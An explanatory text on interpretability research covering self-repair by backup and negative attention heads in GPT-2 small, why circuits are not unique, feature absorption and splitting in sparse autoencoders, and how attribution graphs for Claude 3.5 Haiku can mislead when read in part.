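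### Negative heads and the 39%

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, found that negative heads, like backup heads, contribute to self-repair. They studied head 10.7 on ordinary web text instead of one task. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers tend to predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its score, which makes "war" more likely. This copy suppression accounts for 76.9% of the head's effect on such text and improves the model's predictions overall. Describing head 10.7 as working against the right answer was accurate for sentences about Mary and John, but wrong in general.

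Copy suppression leads to self-repair because a negative head has less to suppress when nothing predicts the copied word. Suppose the name movers add 3 to Mary's score and a negative head subtracts 1, for a total of 2. If we ablate the name movers, the negative head stops subtracting, and the total falls to 0. The total drops by 2, although the name movers were adding 3, so the negative head has made up for a third of the damage without adding anything to Mary's score.

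McDougall and colleagues measured how much of the repair each head accounts for. They took every head after the name movers and compared its contribution to the logit difference before the ablation, x, with its contribution afterwards, y. The share of head c is

(y_c − x_c) ÷ (sum of y − x over all these heads)

Heads 10.7 and 11.10 together account for 39% of the *net* change. The backup heads, by contrast, have little negative effect in the intact model and start to contribute positively after the ablation. The 39% applies to one task in one small model. Because it is a share of the net change, a head whose contribution falls gets a negative share, and the shares of the other heads can then add up to more than 100%.

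McDougall and colleagues point out that both kinds of head cause trouble for automated methods. A method that searches only for helpful components will miss the negative heads, and backup heads make ablation an unreliable measure of importance.

### Conditional Co-Ablation

Gong and colleagues published a method in July 2026 for finding backup heads that single ablations miss. The researcher first chooses a set of components, S, such as the three name movers. For every other head u, the method measures how much ablating u changes the model's output, once with S intact and once with S already ablated. The head's score is

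effect of ablating u with S ablated − effect of ablating u with S intact

A backup gets a high score because it matters only when S is missing. An irrelevant head scores zero, as does a head that matters equally with or without S. If S is head A₁ of the toy transformer, the score of A₂ is positive in the OR gate, negative in the AND gate and zero in the ADDER gate. The method measures changes in all of the model's predictions, so using it doesn't require knowing the right answer.

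Gong and colleagues also prove that testing single components in the intact model can't always distinguish a backup from a useless component. They construct a case in which the two have the same activations, gradients and effect when ablated alone, so they can't be told apart until S is removed.

On the indirect-object circuit, they ranked the 141 heads other than the name movers. A randomly chosen head from the eight known backups ranked above a randomly chosen head from the rest 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. When they replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage when ablated, the figure fell to 40%, below chance. The method was therefore evidently detecting backups for the name movers, not just heads that matter in a damaged model.

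They next tested whether the top eight heads make the circuit more complete. To measure *incompleteness*, they removed the name movers from both the full model and the circuit, then compared how much the logit difference fell in each. If it falls by 0.3 in the full model and 0.8 in the circuit, the incompleteness is 0.5.

| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
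| As Wang and colleagues documented it | 0.30 |
| With the eight top-ranked heads added | 0.24 |
| With eight heads chosen by a rival method | 0.18 |

Adding the eight heads removes about half of the gap. The rival method ranks heads by their effect after the name movers are removed, without subtracting their effect in the intact model. It gets the lowest incompleteness because it picks heads that matter a lot in general, but these heads are less like the known backups. When Gong and colleagues ablated each set along with the name movers, the rival set's effect on the model's predictions was much further from the effect of ablating the real backups. A low incompleteness score therefore doesn't show that a method has found the right heads.

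Gong and colleagues' claim that their own selection closely matches the known backups is only partly true. The match is close when we compare the model's full predictions, but not when we compare the logit difference. Ablating their selection left the logit difference 0.99 away from its value with the known backups ablated, compared with 1.24 for random heads. That is a small improvement, given that the logit difference started at 2.57.

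Gong and colleagues found better evidence that the selected heads carry out the repair. They ablated the name movers and held the eight selected heads at their normal outputs, so that these heads couldn't respond. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90, compared with 0.57 when they held the known backups instead.

The results outside GPT-2 small are more modest. In eight other models, adding the heads the method selected made circuits for repeated sequences more complete than adding random heads did. But in three of the eight, adding the model's next strongest induction heads worked as well or better. The method also requires researchers to name the components to remove, so it can't find backups for a component that nobody has identified yet.

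### Sets of heads that act together

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) looks at much larger sets of heads. The researchers ablated heads to make models write like people with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. They used 11 models, two tasks (telling the story of Cinderella and explaining how to make a sandwich) and three targets: Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia, and aphasia of any type.

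For each combination, a search ablated each head individually and ranked the heads by how far the answer moved towards the target. It then ablated the top heads together, adding one at a time, until a classifier gave the target a probability above 0.5. Finally, it restored every head whose ablation was unnecessary. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 combinations. One successful set contained 578 heads.

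Fifty of the 54 sets had two or more heads, and no head in these sets produced the target effect when ablated alone. This is weaker evidence that the heads interact than it seems because, according to the study, it follows mostly from how the search works. The search stops as soon as it passes 0.5, so it only builds a larger set when no single head is enough.

Simple addition could produce the same result. Suppose that ablating each of six heads raises the probability by 0.09, and that a success requires 0.5. Ablating all six brings the probability to 0.54, which is a success. Ablating any one head alone isn't enough, and restoring any one of the six lowers the total to 0.45. Every head is then "necessary" and none is "sufficient", even though their effects are additive. A yes-or-no outcome therefore isn't enough to distinguish an ADDER gate from the other two gates.

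In another, more informative test, the researchers gave one head its normal output back while the model read the prompt, and left the rest of the set ablated. In the median set, this ended the aphasia-like answer for 83% of the heads. But 80% of these answers were garbled in some other way, and the classifier labelled only 13% as normal speech. If the heads were interchangeable, as in an OR gate, we would expect normal language to return. "Restoring this head removes the aphasia" would accurately describe many of these trials, but most readers would take it to mean that the model had recovered.

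### The same head in another task

A component's role can change with the text even if the model stays the same. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares the indirect-object task with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the same model. A Colored Objects prompt lists things such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of one of them. Both tasks involve copying one of several words from earlier in the text.

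Together, the two circuits had 32 distinct heads and shared 25 of them, or 78%. Merullo and colleagues counted only the most important heads in each task, and they note that there is no exact way to measure overlap. Still, circuits for unrelated tasks can share almost no components, so this much overlap is strong evidence that the model reuses them.

Three of the seven heads that differed were inhibition heads, the counterparts of the S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small. These heads keep the mover heads from copying the repeated name in the indirect-object task. They are also active in Colored Objects, but there they spread their signal over all the colours, including the right one. When Merullo and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from another prompt, the logit difference improved by 1–3%. The description "this head stops the model from copying the wrong word" is therefore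 slightly misleading for Colored Objects, although it is true for the indirect-object task.

The inhibition heads rely on a repeated name for direction, and Colored Objects has no equivalent signal. Merullo and colleagues tested this explanation by adjusting the three inhibition heads and one negative head to act as they do in the indirect-object task. Accuracy on Colored Objects rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the indirect-object circuit. The description of the inhibition heads was therefore sound, but it depended on an unstated condition about the input, as a rule far down a decision list depends on the rules before it.

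Roles can also differ between models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the right answer. In GPT-2 medium, the negative head attends only to the second mention of the wrong name and lowers that name's score. This head was the most important one for the task.

The aphasia study found that the effects of whole sets of heads can also depend on the prompt. Models with a set ablated to produce Broca's or Wernicke's aphasia still had impaired language on other prompts, but the classifier detected the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. A label such as "the Broca heads" would therefore describe little more than the effect on one prompt.

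### Whether a circuit is ever the only explanation

Two researchers can find different circuits for the same behaviour without either making a mistake. Chen and colleagues show this with a model in which A₁ and A₂ feed an AND gate, A₃ and A₄ feed an OR gate, and the output is the sum of the two gates. The smallest circuit that reproduces the output needs A₁ and A₂ but only one of A₃ and A₄, so there are two possible circuits. The smallest circuit whose *removal* destroys the output needs A₃ and A₄ but only one of A₁ and A₂, which gives two more. Each of the four circuits is correct by the standard used to find it, but none contains all four components.

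Each OR gate with two connections doubles the number of circuits that are equally small and equally faithful. A model with ten such gates has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these circuits, and each published diagram shows one of them.

Chen and colleagues found this kind of variation in practice when they ran each search method with 30 random seeds and counted how many connections differed between the resulting circuits. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the indirect-object task, using noising alone rather than noising and denoising together increased the difference by about 90 connections for EdgePruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. EAP is the most stable by this measure, largely because it misses OR gates altogether, so consistent results do not guarantee that a circuit is complete.

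Including every connection of every OR gate would remove this source of variation, but the circuit could still change with the researchers' choice of sentences, ablation method and output measure. A behaviour therefore seems unlikely to have a single correct circuit in the way that a decision list has a single correct reading.

A claim about a circuit can be sound if it states its conditions. One such claim is that the name movers directly raise the score of the right name on sentences of this form when the rest of GPT-2 small is intact. That claim remained true after researchers discovered the backup heads. The discovery refuted a different claim, that GPT-2 small can't do the task without the name movers. Readers who see the name movers in a diagram may assume the second claim when the researchers have shown only the first.

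In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) argue that papers should state such conditions. They list three assumptions behind causal claims from patching experiments: the circuit includes every relevant pathway, the intervention doesn't activate dormant parallel circuits, and the chosen measure reflects the property of interest. The second assumption fails when someone ablates the name movers and treats the drop in performance as the name movers' contribution, because the ablation activates the backup heads.

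Lin and Liu had two people check 30 papers for a section on assumptions of this kind, and they found none. The checkers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they could have missed such sections. In a smaller audit that covered the main text, six of ten papers discussed their assumptions in part, though none did so in a separate section. Many researchers apparently mention their assumptions somewhere, but people who read only the abstract or a diagram won't find them.

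In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) calculated guaranteed limits on how far an SAE's reconstruction can be from the model's real activations. The limits hold for a defined set of inputs built from a sentence and versions of it with synonyms swapped in. For an early layer of GPT-2, no single number in the reconstruction could be off by as much as 1, and the limits were looser in later layers. The guarantee doesn't cover sentences outside the set, so quoting the limit without the set leaves out a condition it depends on. Attribution graphs have an even narrower scope, since each one describes a single prompt.

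## Sparse autoencoder features that divide a concept

A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct a model's activations well and still contain features that don't match their labels, because the reconstruction depends only on the sum of the features. Two features can divide a concept between them in a way that neither label reveals.

### The S feature that skips "short"

The feature for words that start with S comes from an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The SAE has about 16,000 features, of which about 59 are active on an average token. Chanin and colleagues gave the model prompts that list a few words with their first letters, add one more word, and stop where its letter should come. They examined the activations on that last word.

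To tell whether an activation contains the letter, they trained a *linear probe* for each letter, a simple classifier that works directly on the activations. The probe for S also provides a direction in activation space for "starts with S". Feature 6510 lines up with that direction far better than any other feature, and it detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81.

In a prompt with several S words, feature 6510 is active on all of them except "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. The probe still detects the S in "short", and the model can still give the word's first letter. Feature 1085 activates on "short", "SHORT" and other variants, so its natural label is "the word 'short'".

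Chanin and colleagues used ablation to find out which feature supplies the letter. They set each feature to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the difference between the model's score for S and its average score for the other letters. Ablating feature 1085 lowered the difference by more than 6, while ablating any other feature lowered it by less than 0.5.

It could also be that feature 1085 matters only because it identifies the word being spelled, since the model needs that information to spell it. To test this, Chanin and colleagues removed the part of feature 1085's direction that points along the probe's direction, and ablated what was left. The effect disappeared, so it had come from the "starts with S" part of the feature.

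Feature 1085's contribution is easy to overlook because its cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from −1 to 1. But feature 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as feature 6510 is on other S words, so it adds about as much "starts with S" to the activation as feature 6510 does on those words.

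### Why training produces the gap

Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption in a toy dataset with four concepts they had chosen, whose directions were at right angles to one another. They trained an SAE with four features on this dataset. One concept, the parent, was present in 25% of inputs, and each of the others in 5%. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one feature for each. When one of the rarer concepts, the child, occurred only with the parent, the SAE merged the parent into the child's feature.

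The sparsity penalty explains why. Call the parent's direction p and the child's direction c, each of length 1. The parent occurs alone in 20% of inputs, where the activation is p, and together with the child in 5%, where the activation is p + c. Two sets of features reconstruct both kinds of input perfectly:

| | Separate features | Merged features |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the parent feature | p | p |
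| Direction of the child feature | c | (p + c) ÷ √2 |
| Parent and child entries when only the parent is present | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Parent and child entries when both are present | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1.41 |
| Sparsity cost when both are present | 2 | 1.41 |
| Average sparsity cost over all inputs | 0.30 | 0.27 |

The merged features are cheaper and reconstruct the activations equally well, so training prefers them. It can also get there gradually. If the child's feature takes over a share δ of the parent's job, the cost on joint inputs is

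(1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²)

The cost falls steadily from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1, so each small step towards absorption lowers it. Chanin and colleagues prove the same for a simpler penalty that ignores the directions' lengths, where the cost falls from 2 to 1.

The parent is present in 25% of inputs. In the merged solution, the parent feature is inactive on a fifth of these, or 5% of all inputs. Its *recall*, the share of the concept's cases on which it is active, is therefore 80%, and the misreading share of a label naming the parent is 20%.

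A parent feature can have more gaps when the parent has more children. If the parent had ten children, each present in 2% of inputs and never two at once, the parent feature could end up active only on the remaining 5%, giving it a recall of 20%. Each child needs its own feature before it can absorb anything, which may be why Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in SAEs with more features. They also found more in SAEs with fewer features active at a time.

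Absorption can also be partial. When Chanin and colleagues varied the parent's strength in the toy data, the parent feature was often weakly active on joint inputs, which contain both parent and child. The merged direction contains the two in a fixed ratio, so the parent feature has to make up any difference. Its activation was 0.22 when the parent was at full strength and 0 when the parent was at three quarters of full strength. In another variant, where 5% of the child's appearances came without the parent, the parent feature's activation was 0.67 on joint inputs and 1 when the parent occurred alone.

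Replacing the sparsity penalty with a limit on active features doesn't solve the problem. *TopK* SAEs allow only a fixed number of features to be active at once, and *BatchTopK* SAEs apply the limit to the average over a batch of inputs. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on toy data. It arises because merging two features leaves room under the limit for a third.

### An unwritten exception

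The parent feature's effective condition becomes "parent and not child". The two features from Gemma-2-2B behave like two lines of a decision list: if the word is "short", activate feature 1085; otherwise, if it starts with S, activate feature 6510. In a decision list, the exception appears above the rule, and a learned default rule contains "not ab0" as a warning. The label "starts with S" has no such warning, and SAE features have no order that would tell a reader where to look for exceptions. Readers also can't guess the exceptions from general knowledge, as they can with birds and penguins, because nothing about the word "short" suggests it is one.

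The label "starts with S" may describe the effect of adding feature 6510's direction to an activation well, but it is a worse description of when the feature is active. The encoder determines when the feature is active, and it leaves out "short". The decoder determines what the feature adds to the reconstruction, which in the toy model is still the pure parent direction.

Feature 1085 is active when its label suggests, but its direction also contains information that the label doesn't mention. Someone who ablates it to remove the word "short" also removes the information that the word starts with S.

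Chanin and colleagues also tried to change which first letter the model gives for a word by switching off the feature for the true letter and switching on the feature for another. This often worked with the best SAEs, but the averages don't show how much the effect varied between words. The model's answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would produce this pattern, since switching off "starts with S" does nothing on a word where that feature is already off, though there could be other causes.

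First letters are a convenient test because everyone agrees on the right answer. Chanin and colleagues are more concerned about features that have to catch every case, such as those for bias or deceptive behaviour. If a common form of deception had its own feature, the general "deception" feature might not activate on that form.

### Measuring absorption

To measure how often absorption occurs, Chanin and colleagues follow three steps for each letter:

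1. Find the main features for the letter. Start with the one that detects it best, and add another whenever this raises the F1 score by more than 0.03.
2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main features are inactive.
3. Estimate the effect of ablating each feature on these words. Count a case of absorption if the feature with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next.

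The result is

absorption rate = cases of absorption ÷ words with that letter that the probe classifies correctly

"Short" easily passes, with a similarity of 0.12 and a lead of more than 5. Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting the data. They report that other values would work about as well: 0.01 to 0.05 for the rise in F1, up to 0.05 for the similarity, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the lead.

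They call the rate a conservative estimate. It misses cases in which a main feature is weakly active, as in partial absorption, and cases in which two or more features share the absorbed letter, because no single feature has a clearly larger effect than the others. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention heads have copied the letter to the end of the prompt, so ablating features on the word itself has little effect. The rate counts only the cases in which absorption explains why the main feature fails to activate, so it can be lower than the misreading share, which counts every such failure.

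Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replaced the ablation step with a calculation that works at every layer. For each word, let M be the amount that the main features add along the probe's direction, and A the amount that other features add. The word's score is

A ÷ (A + M)

and the SAE's score is the average over all the words that the probe gets right. (A word scores zero if the main features already account for everything the probe detects.) If the main features contribute 6 and others contribute 2, the word scores 0.25. If the main features are silent, it scores 1.

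This version captures partial and shared absorption, but it may overcount. By default, it counts any other feature that contributes positively along the probe's direction as absorbing, including features that overlap with that direction by chance.

A reader needs the first measure to tell whether an inactive feature means the concept is absent. The second is needed for removing a concept by ablating its main features, because it estimates how much of the concept would remain.

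### How common absorption is

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones for Gemma-2-2B and their own SAEs for two other small models. Karvonen and colleagues then trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs, each with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features. Absorption increased with the number of features in all seven designs, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE.

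Meanwhile, label scores generally rose with the number of features, so someone who chose an SAE by its label scores could get features with more gaps. The choice of test texts helps explain this. SAEBench scores each label on 14 texts, four known to activate the feature and ten random. Random texts seldom contain a given rare concept, so the test rarely includes a case where the concept is present but the feature doesn't activate.

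Reconstruction scores are no better at revealing gaps. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) point out in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* that a score can be 0.99 even when 5% of the features behave incorrectly, as long as the others compensate. In absorption, the other features can compensate perfectly, as they do in the toy example.

In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) report two measures of absorption for an existing SAE for Mistral-7B. *Full* absorption, in which all the main features for a letter are below an activation threshold while another feature supplies much of the letter, was 17.0%. *Mean* absorption, which resembles the SAEBench score, was 66.1%. The main features were therefore usually active to some degree. But on average, other features supplied about two thirds of what the SAE represented about the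 letter, so ablating the main features would leave most of it in place.

Dalili and Mahdavi also tested ten families of concepts, including weekdays, countries, colours and animals, on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, the best of three standard designs had a mean absorption of 46.4%, so the problem extends beyond spelling.

### Designs that reduce absorption

The best-known remedy is the *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train one list of features, but require the first few to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes the first, and so on up to the full list. Training minimises the sum of the errors:

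Σ ‖a − reconstruction from the first m features‖²

where the sum runs over the group sizes m.

Suppose the parent feature is in the first group and the child feature is not. On a joint input, p + c, the first group leaves an error of 1 if the parent feature is active and 2 if it is inactive. Leaving the gap therefore adds 1 to the error and reduces the sparsity penalty by only 0.59λ. Chanin and colleagues set λ to 0.00003 in their toy model, so the gap no longer lowers the total loss. But this argument applies only when the specific feature comes in a later group than the general one, so two features that always appear in the same groups could still merge.

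In Bussmann and colleagues' toy data, the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true parents and children, while a standard SAE with the same number of features left gaps. They also show a gap in a small model trained on children's stories. In a standard SAE with 300 features, one feature is active on "she", "her", "girl", and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 features, the matching feature is not active on "Lily", because "Lily" now has its own feature. "Female words" would be a natural label for the general feature in both SAEs.

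Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores in SAEBench. They reconstruct activations somewhat less accurately than the best standard designs and take a little longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs often lose their advantage on many tests when more than 200 features are active at once, which is more than researchers usually allow.

Artificial data, where researchers know the true concepts, provides further support. In *SynthSAEBench* (2026), the features of Matryoshka SAEs matched the true concepts best of five designs, despite poor reconstruction. The wider case for Matryoshka SAEs on language models is less secure. *SAEBench* also reports that they separate concepts better, based partly on two tests, SCR and TPP. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that both tests can give an SAE worse scores the longer it trains, and recommends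 against using them. Chanin did not audit the absorption test because it diagnoses one specific failure and isn't meant to rank SAEs overall.

Matryoshka's advantage may also depend on the model. In Dalili and Mahdavi's experiments on GPT-2 small, BatchTopK had the lowest full absorption on first letters (21.4%) of the standard designs, including Matryoshka. Karvonen and colleagues also saw different patterns in Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, and suggest that such small models represent concepts like spelling too weakly for a fair test.

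*C²R* (2026), a newer design that tries to keep the reconstruction accurate, adds a training term that encourages consistency across samples. It reports the least absorption among designs with accurate reconstruction, a group from which it excludes Matryoshka SAEs. Another newer design, Dalili and Mahdavi's SASA, replaces single features with groups of six that switch on and off together, so a group can represent several variants of a concept without an extra penalty for each active feature.

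| | SASA | Standard designs |
|---|---|---|
| Full absorption, first letters, GPT-2 small | 8.7% | 21.4% (best of three) |
| Mean absorption, concept families, GPT-2 small | 23.9% | 46.4% (best of three) |
| Full absorption, first letters, Mistral-7B | 4.4% | 17.0% (one existing SAE) |
| Prediction quality kept, GPT-2 small | 98.7% | 99.6–99.7% |
| Label score, GPT-2 small | 83.2% | 86.3–88.4% |

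"Prediction quality kept" measures how well the language model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the model's real activations. SASA loses 1.3% of that quality, about three to four times as much as the standard designs.

The improvement on concept families comes largely from the size of the groups. With groups of two instead of six, mean absorption on the families was 43.4%, close to that of the best standard design. A larger group has more room for the variants of a concept, so less of the concept falls outside it. But larger groups are harder to describe. One group in GPT-2 small responds to days, months, years and seasons, and Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that such mixtures may explain the lower label scores.

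### Feature splitting

If specific features absorb every case of a general concept, the general feature has no inputs left to activate on, and the narrower features replace it. This is called *feature splitting*. In the toy example, it would happen if the children covered all 25% of the inputs that contain the parent.

Splitting can be harmless. In another SAE for Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Using both features instead of one raised the F1 score for detecting the letter by about 0.08. Each feature has a simple, roughly true description, and a reader who knows about both can easily combine them. But an auditor who has found only the lowercase feature might label it "starts with L" and miss every capitalised word.

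Splitting is more serious when the general concept disappears from the list of features. Bussmann and colleagues describe a punctuation feature that splits into features for commas, full stops and question marks. Each of the three directions still contains a "punctuation" part, but no feature has that label. Someone who searches the labels for "punctuation" could conclude that the model lacks the concept, although the model may use it. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that only the reconstruction term in SAE training is directly tied to the model's behaviour. The sparsity term determines how finely the SAE divides a concept, whether or not the model divides it that way.

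Splitting also makes the number of features a poor guide to the number of concepts. Bussmann and colleagues cite an earlier finding that when researchers doubled the size of an SAE, only a third of the features in the larger one represented new concepts. The rest represented concepts similar to those in the smaller SAE.

The sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect and merge specific concepts into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, but distinguish it from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues study. Suppose apple, banana and pear are all present in an activation, and each has a direction made up of a shared "fruit" part and an individual part of length α. With a penalty of λ for each active feature, three separate features cost 3λ. A single "fruit" feature costs λ plus a reconstruction error of 3α². For k concepts, the single feature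 is cheaper when

λ > α²k ÷ (k − 1)

With three fruits and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Above it, "fruit" is a correct label with no gaps, but the SAE no longer records which fruits were present, so reading the other features does not help. The formula fits Zhang and colleagues' simulated data well. Their evidence from a real model is less direct, since it concerns how the directions of general and specific features are arranged, not whether particular features are active.

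### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction to represent. Engels and colleagues reported in 2024 that language models can represent the days of the week as points on a circle, in order, with Sunday next to Monday. Dalili and Mahdavi show similar circles for days and months in Mistral-7B. When they moved an activation around the circle, the model's predictions of day or month names changed accordingly.

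A standard SAE has to describe the circle of days using features that each have a single direction. Neighbouring days are about 51° apart. Suppose one feature points at Tuesday, and its activation on each day is the amount by which the cosine of the angle between them exceeds 0.5. The activation is then 0.5 on Tuesday, about 0.12 on Monday and Wednesday, and zero on the other days. "Tuesday" is a reasonable label, but someone who sees the feature weakly active on "Wednesday" may think the model has confused the two days, when the activation only reflects that they are neighbours. The label also leaves out the order of the days, which is visible only when all the features are considered together.

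Adding features along the circle can also lower the sparsity penalty. Two features at right angles can describe any point between them, but a point halfway between them needs an entry of 0.71 for each, for a total penalty of 1.41. With a feature that points straight at it, the penalty is only 1. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that, under a penalty of this kind, adding such a direction lowers the loss even when the existing features already reconstruct everything.

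In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on points from a circle and found that the features divided the circle into arcs. Adding features shortened the arcs and slightly lowered the loss, and the circle could take up dozens of features before the improvement stopped. This could leave few features for rarer concepts. In one simulation, an SAE with 100 million features represented only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the features went to a single common concept.

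Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs waste features on this scale. When they also varied the points' distance from the centre, the SAEs stopped dividing the shape early on. However, months in Mistral-7B do involve many features. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 SAE features that respond to month names, and the 12 that contributed most to the representation of months accounted for only 28% of the activity, so a reader who looked up only those 12 would miss most of it.

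To test how much a few features reveal, Dalili and Mahdavi chose up to six that best detect each of the ten concept families, then trained a classifier on them to identify which member of the family was present. It was right 68.9% of the time with the best standard design and 86.2% with a single SASA group of the same total size. So a set of features can be good at detecting that a text mentions a weekday without reliably identifying which one.

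Even a whole group captures only part of the concept. In prompts where Mistral-7B gave month names a total probability of 86.1%, removing everything in the directions of the main SASA month group lowered that total to 40.9%. Removing random directions had no effect. The group matters, but the model could still often predict a month without it.

### Features for combinations

Concepts that often occur together can also end up in one feature, even when neither implies the other. In an example from Bussmann and colleagues, a red triangle could activate one feature for "red" and one for "triangle", with a total sparsity penalty of 2. A single "red triangle" feature lowers the penalty to 1.41, the same reduction as in absorption. Covering five colours and five shapes takes 10 separate features or 25 combined ones, so combinations become more likely as SAEs grow.

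If a sparse autoencoder has features for both "red" and "red triangle", the "red" feature may not activate on red triangles. Ablating "red" to make the model ignore colour will then fail on red triangles. Ablating "red triangle" to remove the colour will also remove the shape.

Researchers can sometimes find the parts of a combined feature by training a second SAE on the directions of the first. Chanin and colleagues describe earlier work in which this method split an "Einstein" feature into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

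## Feature labels in attribution graphs

An *attribution graph* is a diagram that shows which features influenced other features and the output on one prompt. Most of its boxes have feature labels, so people can read a path through the graph as a short story, such as "the word 'Dallas' activates a Texas feature, which leads to the answer 'Austin'". The story can be wrong because the path leaves out other influences on the answer. It can also be wrong because a label usually summarises the texts that activate a feature, which may reveal little about what the feature does on this prompt.

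### How to build a graph

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by training a *transcoder*. Unlike an SAE, a transcoder uses its features to predict an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the MLP. Their transcoder is *cross-layer*: each feature reads the model's running total at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The predicted MLP output at layer ℓ is

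ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) · f(k), summed over all layers k ≤ ℓ

where f(k) lists how active the features of layer k are, and W_dec(k→ℓ) holds the directions they add at layer ℓ. Putting these predictions in place of every MLP gives the *replacement model*. For an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones.

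That is too inaccurate for explaining a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues adapt the replacement to one prompt. They run the original model on the prompt and add back the transcoder's error at each layer and token. They also fix each attention head's weights on earlier tokens, and the model's internal scaling factors, at their values from that run. The adapted version reproduces the original's output exactly, but it would do so even with a poor transcoder, because the corrections make up any difference. The match is therefore not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

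The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the corrections (called *error nodes*) and the likeliest outputs. The edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the source's activity and w(s→t) is the combined weight of all direct routes between the two. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, and the feature is active if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 4 and receives 3 from Texas features and 2 from "say a capital" features. It is active, but losing either input would switch it off, as in an AND gate. Someone who sees only the edge from Texas can't tell that it isn't enough.

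The attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output along all paths and keep those responsible for roughly 80% of that influence, a threshold they describe as arbitrary. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They then group related features by hand into *supernodes*. In a prompt that asks for the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features respond to "Digital" in different cases and contexts. They merge the three into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

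### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from October 2024. One of their graphs explains why the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Its main path runs from Dallas features to Texas features, then to "say Austin" features and the answer. Several parts of this graph mislead when read alone.

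| Fragment | Standalone reading | What the rest of the graph adds |
|---|---|---|
| Dallas → Texas → say Austin | The model gets from Dallas to Austin only through Texas | Dallas features also promote "Austin" directly |
| Dallas → Austin | The model has memorised the pair and skips the reasoning | The path through Texas operates at the same time |
| Texas → say Austin | Texas is enough to produce "Austin" | The word "capital" activates "say a capital" features, which promote "Austin" too |
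| A late feature that is active just before "Austin" | The feature promotes "Austin" | It lowers the score of "Austin" |

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the feature in the last row regulates the model's confidence, much as the negative heads in GPT-2 small may.

Researchers tested the graph on the original model by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal activity. Suppressing the Dallas features made the model name other state capitals, and suppressing the "say a capital" features made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the path through Texas is real, though it doesn't measure how much the direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin contributes.

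The effects on other features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the direct edges are almost certain to come out as predicted, because their experiments hold attention fixed. The informative results are the indirect effects further along a path. Across 20 prompts, the graphs' influence scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how much ablating one feature changed another. Predictions become much less accurate many layers after the change.

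Published graphs are also a selected sample. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their case studies from those.

### What a path leaves out

Attribution graphs hold attention weights fixed, so they can show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". The graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the answer, but it doesn't show that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, which is how an induction head works.

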